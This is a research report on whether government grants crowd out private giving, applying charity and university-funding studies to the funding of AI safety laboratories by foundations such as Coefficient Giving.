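One reason for the gap is that participants in an experiment know exactly how much the "government" has contributed and that its money does the same thing as theirs. Someone who gives $50 to a hospice probably does not know whether it won a public grant last year, and cannot respond to a grant they have not heard of.

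The field studies also face the selection problem. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In* (Andreoni, 2019) gives the example of a natural disaster, after which both the government and private donors want to give more to the Red Cross.

Selection of this kind can hide a lot of crowding out. In a simple comparison of American non-profit organisations, Payne (1998) found that an extra public dollar left private donations effectively unchanged. After correcting for selection, Payne found that the extra dollar reduced private donations by about 50 cents, not far from the 64 cents in the experiments. But Payne's estimate includes any donations lost because charities cut their own fundraising, which the experiments leave out, so the two numbers may be close partly by chance.

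De Wit and Bekkers also found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to find crowding out than studies of direct government spending. This is mildly encouraging for external grants to safety laboratories, compared with testing by a government institute. Donors may more readily see a state-run service as a replacement for their gifts. Or the agencies that award subsidies may pick organisations that donors also like, which would make the difference partly a selection effect.

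Reviewers have not agreed on why the results vary so widely. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations* concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compare four theories of how public money affects donations and judge that none sufficiently explains the evidence.

### Large donors who reason about outcomes

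The average of 6 cents comes mostly from charities with many donors who pay little attention to public budgets. AI safety has a few very large donors, and some of them fit the theory better. Andreoni says that full crowding out requires donors who judge their gifts by the consequences. A foundation whose staff compare grants by expected results is much closer to this than someone who drops a coin into a collecting tin. The staff will also usually know about a grantee's public funding, because they can ask for its budget.

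The model predicts that in a large population of people who care only about total funding, only the richest give. This prediction fails for ordinary charity, but AI safety funding resembles it, because most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving. This does not prove that its donors think as the model assumes, since they may simply have been rich and worried about AI before most other people were.

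In other ways, large donors fit the theory less well. Someone who has decided to give away most of a fortune will not keep 95 percent of a windfall. In the worked model, crowding out is 1 − *a* when other people pay the tax, so a donor who would spend 60 cents of each extra dollar on AI safety gives only 40 cents less for each public dollar. Large donors can also have motives that resemble a warm glow. A foundation may want a say in what a laboratory studies, or credit for having built it, and would lose both if it left the laboratory's funding to the government.

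The assumption that each donor takes the others' gifts as given is also doubtful when there are so few donors. A large foundation can talk to the government before either has decided. It might hold back to see whether the government will pay, which would produce more crowding out than the model predicts, or promise to continue its support if the government joins in, which would produce less.

The average effect of government grants on giving to ordinary charities is a poor guide when one foundation provides most of the money. A foundation that cares only about results will probably cut its gift to a laboratory that wins a large public grant. It will move the money to other AI safety projects if they are almost as good as the laboratory, or to its other causes if the laboratory was the only safety project it preferred to those causes.

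## Charities that raise less money after a public grant

A donor who hears about a public grant may decide to give less. Gifts can also fall because the charity that won the grant stops asking for them, even if donors are as willing to give as before.

A homeless shelter that needs $1 million a year might raise it by writing to people who live nearby. If it wins a public grant of $300,000, it needs only $700,000 from them, so it sends fewer letters. Some people who would have given $50 get no letter and give nothing, though they may not know about the grant. Economists call this fundraising crowding out, or indirect crowding out. In direct crowding out, donors themselves decide to give less because of the grant, and this is the only kind the neutrality theorem covers. A government can do little about how donors view its grants, but it can require a charity to keep raising money.

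### Why a charity would stop asking

Andreoni explains that most charities set a funding goal for the year and more or less stop raising money when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would still bring in more than a dollar. A company that earned $5 from each extra dollar of advertising would buy more advertising, but charity managers cannot keep any surplus for themselves, and many see fundraising as a distraction from the charity's work.

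Donors also dislike heavy spending on fundraising. Andreoni and Payne mention in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011) that the rating service Charity Navigator gave its lowest rating to food banks that raised less than $5 for each dollar they spent on fundraising. A charity that kept spending on fundraising until the last dollar spent brought in only one dollar would look wasteful.

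An earlier study, *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2003), tested whether grants reduce fundraising. It used 14 years of tax returns from 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations. A $1,000 grant reduced fundraising spending by $265 at the arts organisations and by $54 at the social service organisations.

### Separating the charity's response from the donors'

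The 2011 study was the first to measure how many gifts a charity loses because it cuts its fundraising. It covers 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002 that provided social services such as housing, food and help with finding work. The average charity received $787,000 a year in private donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

Andreoni and Payne estimated that each dollar of grant reduced private gifts by 75.7 cents and fundraising spending by 14.1 cents, and that each dollar of fundraising brought in $5.64. Multiplying the last two numbers gives the gifts lost because the charity asked less:

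0.141 × $5.64 ≈ $0.80

This is slightly more than the total loss of 75.7 cents, so gifts would have risen by about 4 cents if the charity had kept up its fundraising. The table applies these estimates to a grant of $100,000.

| Effect of a $100,000 grant | Change |
|---|---|
| Gifts lost because the charity asks less | −$79,800 |
| Gifts gained from donors' own response | +$4,100 |
| Private gifts in total | −$75,700 |
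| Saved on fundraising | +$14,100 |
| Money for the charity's work, including the grant | +$38,400 |

So *d* is about 0.76, and the charity has only $38,400 more to spend on its work. If it had maintained its fundraising, it would have had $104,100 more.

A simple comparison misses these effects and suggests that grants slightly increase gifts. To correct for selection, Andreoni and Payne used the seniority of each state's members of Congress as an instrument for grants, since senior members may influence where federal money goes. Their instruments for fundraising were the charity's debts and its spending on rent and utilities, which push a charity to raise more and which donors rarely know about when they give.

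The seniority instrument is not very convincing. It is only weakly related to grants, and charities in states with more senior members received less, the opposite of what most people would expect. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may instead bring home money that goes directly to individuals. They used a statistical method that copes better with weak instruments, and two other methods gave nearly the same result.

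The working paper version of *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2010) puts total crowding out at about 72 percent, while the published abstract gives about 75 percent. The difference is trivial given the margin of error, which runs from about 18 to 134 cents per dollar. The 4-cent estimate of the donors' own response is also uncertain, because it is a small difference between two large, imprecise numbers.

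When Andreoni and Payne left out one type of charity at a time, the loss in donations ranged from 55 to 77 cents per grant dollar, and reduced fundraising always explained at least 80 percent of it. Adding environmental charities increased the loss to 126 cents, but it fell to 72 cents when they removed groups concerned with natural resources. The evidence that grants reduce fundraising, and gifts as a result, is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

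### Who gets the gifts that a charity loses

Some of the donations that a charity loses after a grant may go to other charities instead. Andreoni and Payne note that nobody has estimated how much. If half went to charities with the same purpose, crowding out across the field would be 0.76 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.38.

Canadian tax records are more informative here because they list money from foundations and other charities separately. In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) studied about 12,000 Canadian social service and community charities over up to 15 years. Each dollar of public grants reduced a charity's private income by an estimated 83 to 98 cents, depending on the instrumental variables used.

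| Source of private income | Loss per dollar of grant |
|---|---|
| Gifts with a tax receipt, mostly from individuals | 19 to 36 cents |
| Galas, sponsorships and other fundraising events | 27 to 55 cents |
| Foundations and other charities | 15 to 30 cents |

Andreoni and Payne point out that the money in the last row will probably stay in the charitable sector, since someone has already donated it. They estimate that it is about a third of the total loss.

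Andreoni and Payne also conclude that individuals who were still asked to donate gave more after a grant, while foundations gave less. The evidence that foundations gave less is thin. The foundations' own decisions account for 14 of the 30 cents at the high estimate, but only 1 of the 17 cents at the low estimate, which Andreoni and Payne use.

The role of fundraising is uncertain in Canada too. Estimates of the cut in fundraising range from 2 to 22 cents per dollar of grant, depending on the instruments used. Andreoni and Payne used the 22-cent estimate, which implies that reduced fundraising explains more than the whole loss. With the 2-cent estimate, it would explain only about 10 cents of an 86-cent loss. In his later summary, Andreoni attributes 64 percent of the loss to reduced fundraising.

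### When a grant attracts gifts

Donors can also learn about a charity's quality from its public grant. Suppose a donor thinks a new laboratory is equally likely to be good or weak, and knows that government reviewers fund 40 percent of good applicants and 10 percent of weak ones. Out of 100 such laboratories, 20 good ones and 5 weak ones would win grants. So 80 percent of the winners are good, and the donor becomes more willing to give to one of them. A donor who was already 95 percent sure that the laboratory was good becomes 99 percent sure, so the grant hardly changes that donor's willingness to give.

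Gayle cites a test of this idea by the economist Garth Heutel, whose results support it. Grants attracted private gifts, and the effect was larger for younger charities, which donors probably know less about. Heutel also tested whether private gifts affect government grants. A government might give less to a charity that already has plenty of private money, or more if it sees private gifts as a sign of quality. Heutel found no evidence of either. If the same is true of AI safety, a foundation that supports a laboratory early on needn't worry about reducing the laboratory's chances of a public grant later.

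A grant can also get a large project started. If a laboratory needs a $10 million computing cluster, foundations may be unwilling to contribute $3 million when the cluster might never be finished. If the government pays $7 million, a single foundation can cover the rest. But if the government pays the whole $10 million, the foundation has no reason to contribute. Andreoni says such grants can crowd gifts in or out, depending on the size of the investment.

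The British lottery provides some of the best evidence of crowding in. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications that charities made between 2002 and 2005 for lottery grants of over £60,000. A panel of citizens scored the applications and then met to choose the winners, sometimes picking a charity that scored slightly lower than one it rejected. The researchers compared how winners' and losers' incomes changed after the decision. Winning raised a charity's total income well beyond the year of the award, and the evidence for crowding in was strongest among charities with incomes below £1 million.

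According to Andreoni, the applicants usually wanted money for a distinct new activity. This may explain why the results differ from the American ones. A charity that wins money for a new activity still has to pay for its old ones, so it can't stop fundraising.

Gayle's recent study of 3,655 American non-profits also found effects in both directions. Gayle used a structural model, which is a model of how donors and charities make decisions, fitted to data, to simulate a 20 percent larger grant to one charity in each postal area. Where several charities competed for gifts, the recipient lost an average of 59 cents in gifts per extra grant dollar in about 45 percent of cases and gained an average of 87 cents in the rest. The average weighted by frequency is a gain of about 22 cents. For all the charities in an area combined, the same calculation gives an average loss of about 18 cents, so a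 study of recipients alone could find crowding in even where total gifts to the area's charities fell.

Gayle assumes that charities have no fundraising target and keep raising money until the extra gifts no longer cover the cost, including staff time. In slightly more than half of the simulated cases, such a charity responded to a grant by raising more. Andreoni and Payne's finding that an extra dollar of fundraising brings in more than $5 suggests that many real charities stop much earlier. For charities with no local competitors, Gayle's model predicts an average fundraising cut of 116 percent, which is impossible, and a loss of more than $118 in gifts per dollar of grant. This is reason to be cautious about the model's other dollar figures too.

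### Laboratories that depend on a few foundations

AI safety non-profits get most of their private money from a few professional grantmakers, so the 75 percent figure does not apply directly to them. Andreoni and Payne left out charities that never reported any fundraising spending, because those charities had no fundraising to cut. Their sample would not have included a safety laboratory without fundraising staff. If a foundation follows the field closely and approaches laboratories itself, a laboratory that stops asking for money may lose nothing.

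A public grant could still reduce private funding if a laboratory's director stops applying to foundations once the budget is full. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $3 million next year and would have asked three foundations for $1 million each. It wins a public grant of $1 million and applies to only two of them. It has lost $1 million of private money, so *d* is 1, although no foundation decided to give it less.

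It is unclear how often this would happen. In their earlier work, Andreoni and Payne found that grants reduced what charities spent on professional fundraisers but had no noticeable effect on the part of officers' salaries that went to fundraising. This suggests that directors who write their own applications might not cut back much, though salary records are a crude measure of how directors use their time. Directors who could hire more good researchers also have a reason to keep applying.

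A laboratory that gets all its private money from foundations could lose much more than the 15 to 30 cents per dollar that the Canadian charities lost. Foundations and other charities provided only about 27 percent of those charities' private income and accounted for roughly 17 to 33 percent of the loss, about what one would expect from their share. The Canadian charities were also tiny, averaging about $49,000 a year in private income, and their directors may plan very differently from those of a laboratory that spends millions.

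A high *d* would do less harm in AI safety than among ordinary charities. A household that doesn't get a fundraising letter may never give its $50 to charity, but a foundation with a fixed AI safety budget will still spend its $1 million in the field.

Andreoni and Payne mention that fundraisers find the first gift from a donor much harder to get than later ones. A laboratory director who stops asking a foundation for money during a three-year public grant may therefore have to win the foundation over again afterwards.

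Public programmes could also reduce the private income of laboratories that apply for grants but win none, because a director who spends a month on a government application has less time to write to foundations. *d* would not include this loss. Andreoni and Payne knew of no estimates of what charities spend on applying for grants and administering them.

How much other funders learn from a public grant probably also depends on the laboratory. Coefficient Giving's staff would learn little from a grant to a laboratory they have funded for years. They might learn more from a grant to a new group at a university they have never dealt with, particularly if the government's reviewers know the group's subject better than the staff do.

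## Public grants and private gifts in university science

Universities resemble the recipients of AI safety grants more closely than food banks or homeless shelters do. They are non-profit and publish most of their findings, and one laboratory may have money from a government agency, a foundation and a company at the same time. Some public grants for AI safety, such as those from AI Forge, go directly to universities.

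American universities also report to the NSF every year how much each academic field spent on research and where the money came from. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) used the data for 2010 to 2014, the first years in which the NSF's survey listed non-profit funders separately. The federal government paid for 63 percent of the research and the universities paid for 19 percent. Companies, non-profits, and state and local governments each paid for 5 or 6 percent. In mathematics and computer science, the federal share was 74 percent.

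### Departments with more federal money

Lanahan and colleagues followed 3,460 academic fields, each roughly equivalent to a department, at 266 universities. A department with 1 percent more federal money received 0.41 percent more from non-profits, 0.47 percent more from companies and 0.22 percent more from state and local governments.

These elasticities are close to the one for defence research, but they imply far less extra private money because private funders pay for so little university science. The average life science department at a public university received about $22 million from the federal government, $2.4 million from non-profits and $1.7 million from companies. An extra $224,000 of federal money was associated with about $12,800 more from non-profits and $8,900 more from companies, a combined increase of just under 10 cents per federal dollar.

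Even this small gain may not be an effect of the grants. A department that hires a famous professor will attract more money from every source for years. To address this, Lanahan and colleagues used earlier funding levels as instruments, but those levels may reflect the same professor's arrival. Their 61 instruments failed a standard validity test, though the test is unreliable with that many. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

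The elasticities are also sensitive to first gifts. Departments had no non-profit money in about 30 percent of the yearly observations, and the researchers replaced each zero with $1 to take logarithms. Going from nothing to a $50,000 gift therefore counts as a 50,000-fold increase in a department's non-profit funding.

Across all departments of mathematics and computer science, Lanahan and colleagues found no effect that was consistent across their methods. Among departments in the top quarter of their field by research spending, they found the largest elasticities in the study, 1.06 for non-profits and 1.21 for companies. This is only weak evidence that government funding for AI safety at leading universities would attract private money, because the researchers tested dozens of combinations of subject, funder and type of university, and a few large results would probably appear by chance.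 Even an elasticity of 1.21 would bring in at most about 16 cents of private money per federal dollar, if the top departments had the same mix of funders as the rest.

Earlier studies found larger effects. According to Lanahan and colleagues, the economist Arthur Diamond estimated in 1999 that each extra federal dollar for basic research led companies to spend 62 cents more. *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2014) covers the years 1998 to 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Using an instrumental variable, it found that each federal dollar brought a university 26 cents from non-federal sources, which include state governments as well as private funders.

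In an earlier version, *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2009) put the gain at 33 cents and found that it was larger at lower-ranked universities and those with little previous funding. They suggest that other funders treat a federal grant as a sign of quality, which would match Heutel's results for young charities. Lanahan and colleagues' life sciences results also fit this explanation, because the effect was robust only in departments outside the top quarter.

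The pattern changed after 2003, when the NIH budget stopped growing quickly. *The Snowball Effect of Federal Research Funding*, a conference paper, summarises Blume-Kohout and colleagues' results for 2004 to 2010. Federal and other money still rose and fell together at less research-intensive universities, but became substitutes at research-intensive ones. This may be because research-intensive universities had the contacts and staff to find other money when federal grants became harder to win. If so, the same university could show crowding in while public budgets grow and substitution when they shrink.

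### Researchers who lose a federal grant

Researchers can test for crowding out by looking at what happens when public funding is cut. If public grants had been keeping private money away, some of it should come back.

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues ran this test using the payroll records of research grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They found 61 narrow federal programmes, such as one for cardiovascular disease research, whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had depended on one of those programmes, including students and staff, with about 16,700 who depended on programmes without such a cut.

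This is a better design than a comparison of departments, because the cuts had little to do with the merits of the people affected. Agencies often cut one programme just so they could give another more money that year. Babina and colleagues also found that patents and start-ups in the same areas of the wider economy did not change after the cuts, which suggests that the cuts had not followed a decline in the subject's prospects.

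After a cut in public funding, a researcher's total funding fell by 14 percent. Private funding rose by 15 percent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. In fields where private funders were already active, private funding rose by 29 percent, though the evidence for this is only slightly stronger.

By a rough calculation, private funders replaced only about 5 to 13 cents of each federal dollar lost. The average researcher got about 80 percent of their money from the federal government and 13 percent from private funders. After a cut, the federal share fell by 4 percentage points and the private share rose by 3. A researcher who started with $100,000 would end up with $86,000, including about $65,000 of federal money and just under $14,000 of private money. They would have lost about $15,000 of federal money and gained about $800 of private money, or 5 cents per lost dollar.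 Using the 15 percent rise in private funding instead gives 13 cents. The figure was probably higher where private funders were already active.

Across the field as a whole, private money could replace even less of the lost federal funding, because researchers who lose federal grants may win private grants that would otherwise have gone to colleagues who kept their federal ones.

| Study | Period | Other money counted | Change per extra federal dollar |
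|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, as Lanahan and colleagues report it | before 1999 | Companies | +62 cents |
| Blume-Kohout and colleagues (2014) | 1998–2003 | All non-federal sources | +26 cents |
| Lanahan and colleagues, life sciences at public universities | 2010–2014 | Companies and non-profits | +10 cents |
| Babina and colleagues, reading the cuts in reverse | 2001–2017 | Companies and non-profits | −5 to −13 cents |

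In the last two rows, one study finds that federal money attracts private money and the other that it displaces it, but both effects are close to zero. The study by Babina and colleagues deserves more weight because it handles selection better. Its figures put *d* for university research at about 0.1 or less, far below the 0.76 that Andreoni and Payne estimated for American charities. The difference may arise because a university laboratory usually doesn't have a fixed fundraising target, and a professor with one grant can use another to hire more students.

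Private money also changed what the researchers produced. After a federal funding cut, they published about 15 percent fewer papers, with the largest declines in basic and highly cited work, and became roughly twice as likely to be named on a patent. Babina and colleagues attribute this partly to funding terms, since company contracts usually give the sponsor broad rights to the results, while federal grants leave researchers free to publish. Of these patents that were owned by companies, over 40 percent belonged to a company that had funded research at the university.

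A safety team that replaced a public grant with a company contract might face similar terms. If it developed a test for deceptive models, the sponsor could have a say in whether competitors and regulators could use it. The public would then lose some of the benefit, even though the team's budget had recovered. Money from a foundation that wants the results published would avoid this problem. The study's figures combine companies with non-profits, so they do not show how often each replaced public funding.

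Governments may also cut research funding when private funding grows. In 2004, DARPA's budget for university computer science fell from $214 million to $123 million, and the government said one reason was that companies were paying for more university research. Officials could make the same argument about AI safety, given how much philanthropies and frontier companies already spend on it.

### The military's retreat in the 1970s

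The cuts that Babina and colleagues studied were short. Most of the programmes recovered within three years, so a private funder might reasonably have waited for the federal money to come back. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines a much longer withdrawal. From 1945 to 1970, the Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of American university research, and the most important one in the physical sciences and engineering. Under political pressure, it cut this funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the money never fully came back.

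The numbers of university scientists and new PhDs fell after the cuts, as did the amount of research. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some became more likely to patent. But innovation that drew on science appears to have declined across the related technologies, and the United States lost some of its lead in fields the military had driven.

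Other funders of university science in the 1970s, public or private, evidently did not make up the difference, since the number of scientists fell. But this doesn't show that military money had driven private funders away, because foundations and companies may never have been willing to pay for physics on that scale.

The comparison is also between universities after the cuts and the same universities had military funding continued. It does not show that physics or engineering ended up smaller than if the military had never paid for them. A government considering a new safety programme needs the second comparison, because its alternative is not to start one.

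The move to industry would have different effects in AI safety. When a physicist left a university for a company in 1975, open science lost a researcher. A safety researcher who joins a frontier company may continue the same work with better access to its models, or may end up improving its products.

### What foundations did after the cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration began terminating and freezing federal research grants on a large scale. Several science foundations responded by providing new money or reallocating existing funds.

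Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) describes some of the largest responses. The Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and basic science, promised $45 million for research institutions in New York state to hire 55 junior professors, and added about $34 million to two other programmes. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose grants had stopped or been delayed. In a survey by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, an association of funders, nearly 80 percent of respondents were changing their grants or considering it.

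Some of this was probably not extra money. The Moore Foundation's $55 million was part of the more than $210 million it spent on science in 2025. If the foundation would have spent that much anyway, it helped postdoctoral researchers at the expense of its other scientific projects. The Simons Foundation, however, planned to spend more than usual on the best applications in mathematics and physics.

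These gifts come to about $135 million, some of it spread over several years. Grant Witness, a group that tracks the cuts, estimates that university researchers have lost more than $500 million from disrupted NIH grants (Deng, 2026, *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*). These two figures don't show what share of the loss foundations replaced, because the foundations' money went largely to mathematics, physics and other sciences outside medicine, and both sums leave out many other donors and agencies.

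The episode is also a poor test because total federal spending fell much less than one would expect from the headlines. The Department of Health and Human Services says the NIH provided more money in the year to September 2025 than in the year before. Courts and settlements have helped restore about 4,550 of the nearly 5,800 NIH grants that Grant Witness counted as disrupted. The administration proposed cutting federal funding for basic and applied research by 37 percent in 2026, but Congress passed a nearly flat budget.

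Uncertainty about funding also did harm. Doctoral programmes at 55 major research universities admitted 15 percent fewer students in autumn 2026 than in autumn 2025, when admissions had already fallen sharply. An oceanographer in San Diego who still had several federal grants let his team shrink from 18 people to 12.

Researchers have also turned to private funders. Peter Stone, who heads the computing school at the University of Texas at Austin, told Deng that he is increasingly approaching foundations and companies such as Honda and Lockheed Martin while still competing for federal grants. A researcher in Los Angeles now coordinates with local non-profits so that their applications do not compete for the same money.

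Foundations could not have made up for a cut as large as the one the administration proposed. Philanthropy paid for about 15 percent of basic and applied research at American universities and non-profit institutes in 2023, or 21 percent counting income from endowments and other past gifts. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) puts philanthropic support in 2024 at $27.0 billion, apparently including that income, and federal support at $63.3 billion. A 37 percent cut to that federal support would be about $23 billion, so philanthropists would have had to nearly double their spending to replace it. Harvey Fineberg, the Moore Foundation's retired president, told Physics Today that foundations can fill small funding gaps but not very large ones.

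### When private funders do not come back

Suppose private funders give a field $20 million a year, and a government adds $10 million a year for three years and then stops. If the grants displace some of the private money and that money never returns, the field ends up with less each year than it had before the grants began.

| | Field-level crowding out of 0.6 | Field-level crowding out of 0.14 |
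|---|---|---|
| Annual funding before the programme | $20m | $20m |
| During the programme | $24m | $28.6m |
| Afterwards, if private funders return | $20m | $20m |
| Afterwards, if they do not | $14m | $18.6m |
| Time until the losses cancel the three years of gains | 2 years | about 18 years |

The right-hand column uses the worked example from the start of this report, in which a foundation kept most of the displaced money in the field. At that rate, even if none of the lost funding returned, the loss would take a long time to outweigh what the programme had added, compared with only two years at a rate of 0.6.

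In the neutrality theorem from the theory of public goods, a donor who gives less because the government pays will give more again when the government stops, so the theorem does not predict a lasting loss of funding. But it does not account for the possibility that, by then, a foundation may have promised the money to other causes for several years and the staff who understood the field may have left.

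Many science foundations see their job as paying for new and risky ideas until they are solid enough for federal funding. At Arizona State University, for example, donors paid for early work on a compact X-ray laser, and large federal grants followed. Mark Raizen, a physicist whose work depends mostly on philanthropy, told Physics Today that foundations do not fund work continuously, because something that has been proven is no longer high-risk. If a federal agency takes over a project and then drops it, the foundation that first funded it may therefore consider it too established to fund again. *The Role of Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026), Universities Research Association's report of a forum of foundations and universities, describes this division of labour as increasingly strained now that federal money is less reliable.

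The evidence that private funding falls because public grants arrive, and then stays low after the grants end, is weak. The university studies mostly found little or no initial fall. Foundations seem to have replaced only a small part of the 2025 federal cuts, but this may simply mean that they had never withdrawn much. Babina and colleagues found that private funding rose slightly after federal cuts instead of staying low, though the increase may have come from new funders rather than returning ones.

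There is better evidence that people lost to research do not come back. Later funding cannot quickly reverse the loss of the scientists who left universities in the 1970s or the doctoral students whom universities did not admit in 2025 and 2026. A short public programme could do similar harm in AI safety, without displacing any private money, if it drew researchers into jobs that ended with the grants.

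University science and AI safety also have different main funders. The federal government gives universities and research institutes more than twice as much as philanthropists do, whereas in AI safety, philanthropies give far more than Britain's two grant funds. Safety philanthropies are large enough, for now, to fill any gap left by a cancelled grant programme. If every backer of the Alignment Project withdrew, Coefficient Giving could replace the £27 million with about a tenth of what it committed to technical safety and fieldbuilding in 2025. Governments would find it much harder to replace the philanthropies. A 10 percent cut in philanthropic giving would remove about $57 million a year, which is more than the two British funds will pay out in total.

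These proportions could change quickly. One percent of what the American government spends on research at universities and non-profit institutes is about $630 million, more than all the philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2025. A programme of that size would be small by federal standards, but it could become the field's largest source of grants. If private funders moved their money elsewhere and Congress then ended the programme, they would have to replace hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

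## What the main AI safety philanthropies would do with freed money

When a government takes over the costs of a safety laboratory, a foundation that had been paying them can keep paying, fund other safety work, move the money to another cause, or hold it for later. The retained share, *r*, is the fraction of the withdrawn money that the foundation spends on other safety work. Money held for later counts toward *r* only once the foundation spends it on safety work it would not otherwise have funded.

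Suppose a foundation takes $1 million away from a laboratory that has won a public grant. It gives $500,000 to another safety project and $200,000 to a global health charity, and holds the remaining $300,000. If half of the held money eventually goes to safety work, *r* is 0.65. Someone who studied only the first year would estimate it at 0.5.

### What grantmakers call funging

Grantmakers call crowding out "funging", from "fungibility". One donor funges with another when the first donor's gift leads the second to give less. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, explains how it allows for this in *Revisiting leverage* (2018). It estimated that without the Against Malaria Foundation, a typical extra distribution of malaria nets would have about a 40 percent chance of going unfunded. In the other 60 percent of cases, the foundation's money would free another funder's money.

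GiveWell gave that 60 percent some value by estimating what the other funders would do with their freed money. Its combined adjustment lowered the charity's estimated cost-effectiveness by only about 20 percent. A government could judge a safety grant the same way, by asking how likely a foundation would have been to fund the work otherwise and how useful the foundation's next project would be.

Funging, where one donor gives less because another gives more, gives donors a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first can keep their money, so both have a reason to stay silent and wait.

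That year, a donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted the charity to raise $6.3 million in total, but the donor wanted it to raise more. If GiveWell had fully offset the gift, it would have recommended $1 million less from other donors, and the total would have stayed at $6.3 million. If the donor had waited to tell GiveWell until the others had given, the total would have been $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, so the gift displaced half its value in other donations, and *d* was 0.5.

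GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three rules for a large foundation. The table applies them to a laboratory that needs $4 million.

| Foundation's rule | Gift without a public grant | Gift after a $1m public grant | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging: fill whatever gap is left | $4m | $3m | 1 |
| Splitting: pay half of the need, whatever others do | $2m | $2m | 0 |
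| Matching: add a dollar for each dollar from others | 0 | $1m | −1 |

The foundation was Good Ventures, which belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is now Coefficient Giving's largest funder. GiveWell advised it against funging, because other donors would realise that their gifts only saved Good Ventures money. It recommended that Good Ventures fill all of the most valuable funding gaps and pay for half of the rest. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told Open Philanthropy (2016), as Coefficient was then called, that splitting was a defensible solution, partly because it doesn't require talks with every donor.

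Good Ventures replaced this rule in 2016 with a budget that did not depend on the size of the charities' funding gaps. Splitting also works less well over several years than within one because, as GiveWell acknowledged, a gift this year can lead Good Ventures to expect more from other donors next year and give less itself.

### How Coefficient treats a grantee's other income

These rules were for global health. For AI safety, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes a practice closer to matching. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want no single funder to provide more than a minority of their money, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. If a laboratory accepts at most half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $2 million elsewhere, it can take $2 million from Good Ventures. A $1 million public grant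 raises that limit to $3 million. If Good Ventures pays the extra $1 million, *d* is −1.

This works only if the grantee has already reached its limit, and some organisations are far from it. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that since 2022 Epoch has received about $47.8 million from Coefficient and about $2.2 million in total from the other donors whose larger gifts it lists with amounts. If an organisation like this won a public grant, it might use the money to depend less on Coefficient, which would make *d* positive.

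Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gives several reasons why organisations that Coefficient likes can still be short of money. His reasons suggest different responses to a public grant:

- The organisation wants more varied funders. A public grant could unlock money from Coefficient.
- Its extra work would be useful but falls below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient was not going to pay, so a public grant displaces nothing.
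- Coefficient funded it recently, or has not had time to consider a larger grant. A public grant may fill the gap before Coefficient gets to it, and so displace money that Coefficient would have given later.

Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient, was answering a question about funding gaps in general, not public grants. But judging by his answer, Coefficient's *d* probably differs between grantees.

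### Whether Coefficient's money would stay in AI safety

Coefficient Giving's recent growth is the best evidence that it would spend freed money on other AI safety work. According to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund lists the $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient's post counts biosecurity separately. A funder expanding this fast has many other safety projects in mind.

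Coefficient also says the field needs more money. In 2025 it said it could usually point outside donors to safety projects that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in the field. Two things weaken this as evidence for a high *r*. Some of those projects are good opportunities for outsiders because Good Ventures chooses not to fund them or because the grantee needs a different donor, and money freed at Good Ventures could not fill those gaps. Coefficient was also trying to recruit donors, which gave it a reason to stress the need.

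A shortage of staff may matter more than a shortage of projects. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint and that it expects to keep turning down good proposals. Muehlhauser estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money usually goes unspent for another year. If public grants freed $30 million that Coefficient would have spent on renewing old grants, its staff would save the time they spend on those renewals. But founding new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar, so the money could easily go unspent for a year or more.

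Money spent later does less good if the research has to be done before AI becomes much more powerful. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* considers a large funder that spends the same amount each year until its capital runs out. If its capital would last 20 years and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives in five, it will have spent only a quarter of its capital by then. Good Ventures may be less likely to hold money that long. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz are approaching the rate of giving that would spend down their fortune.

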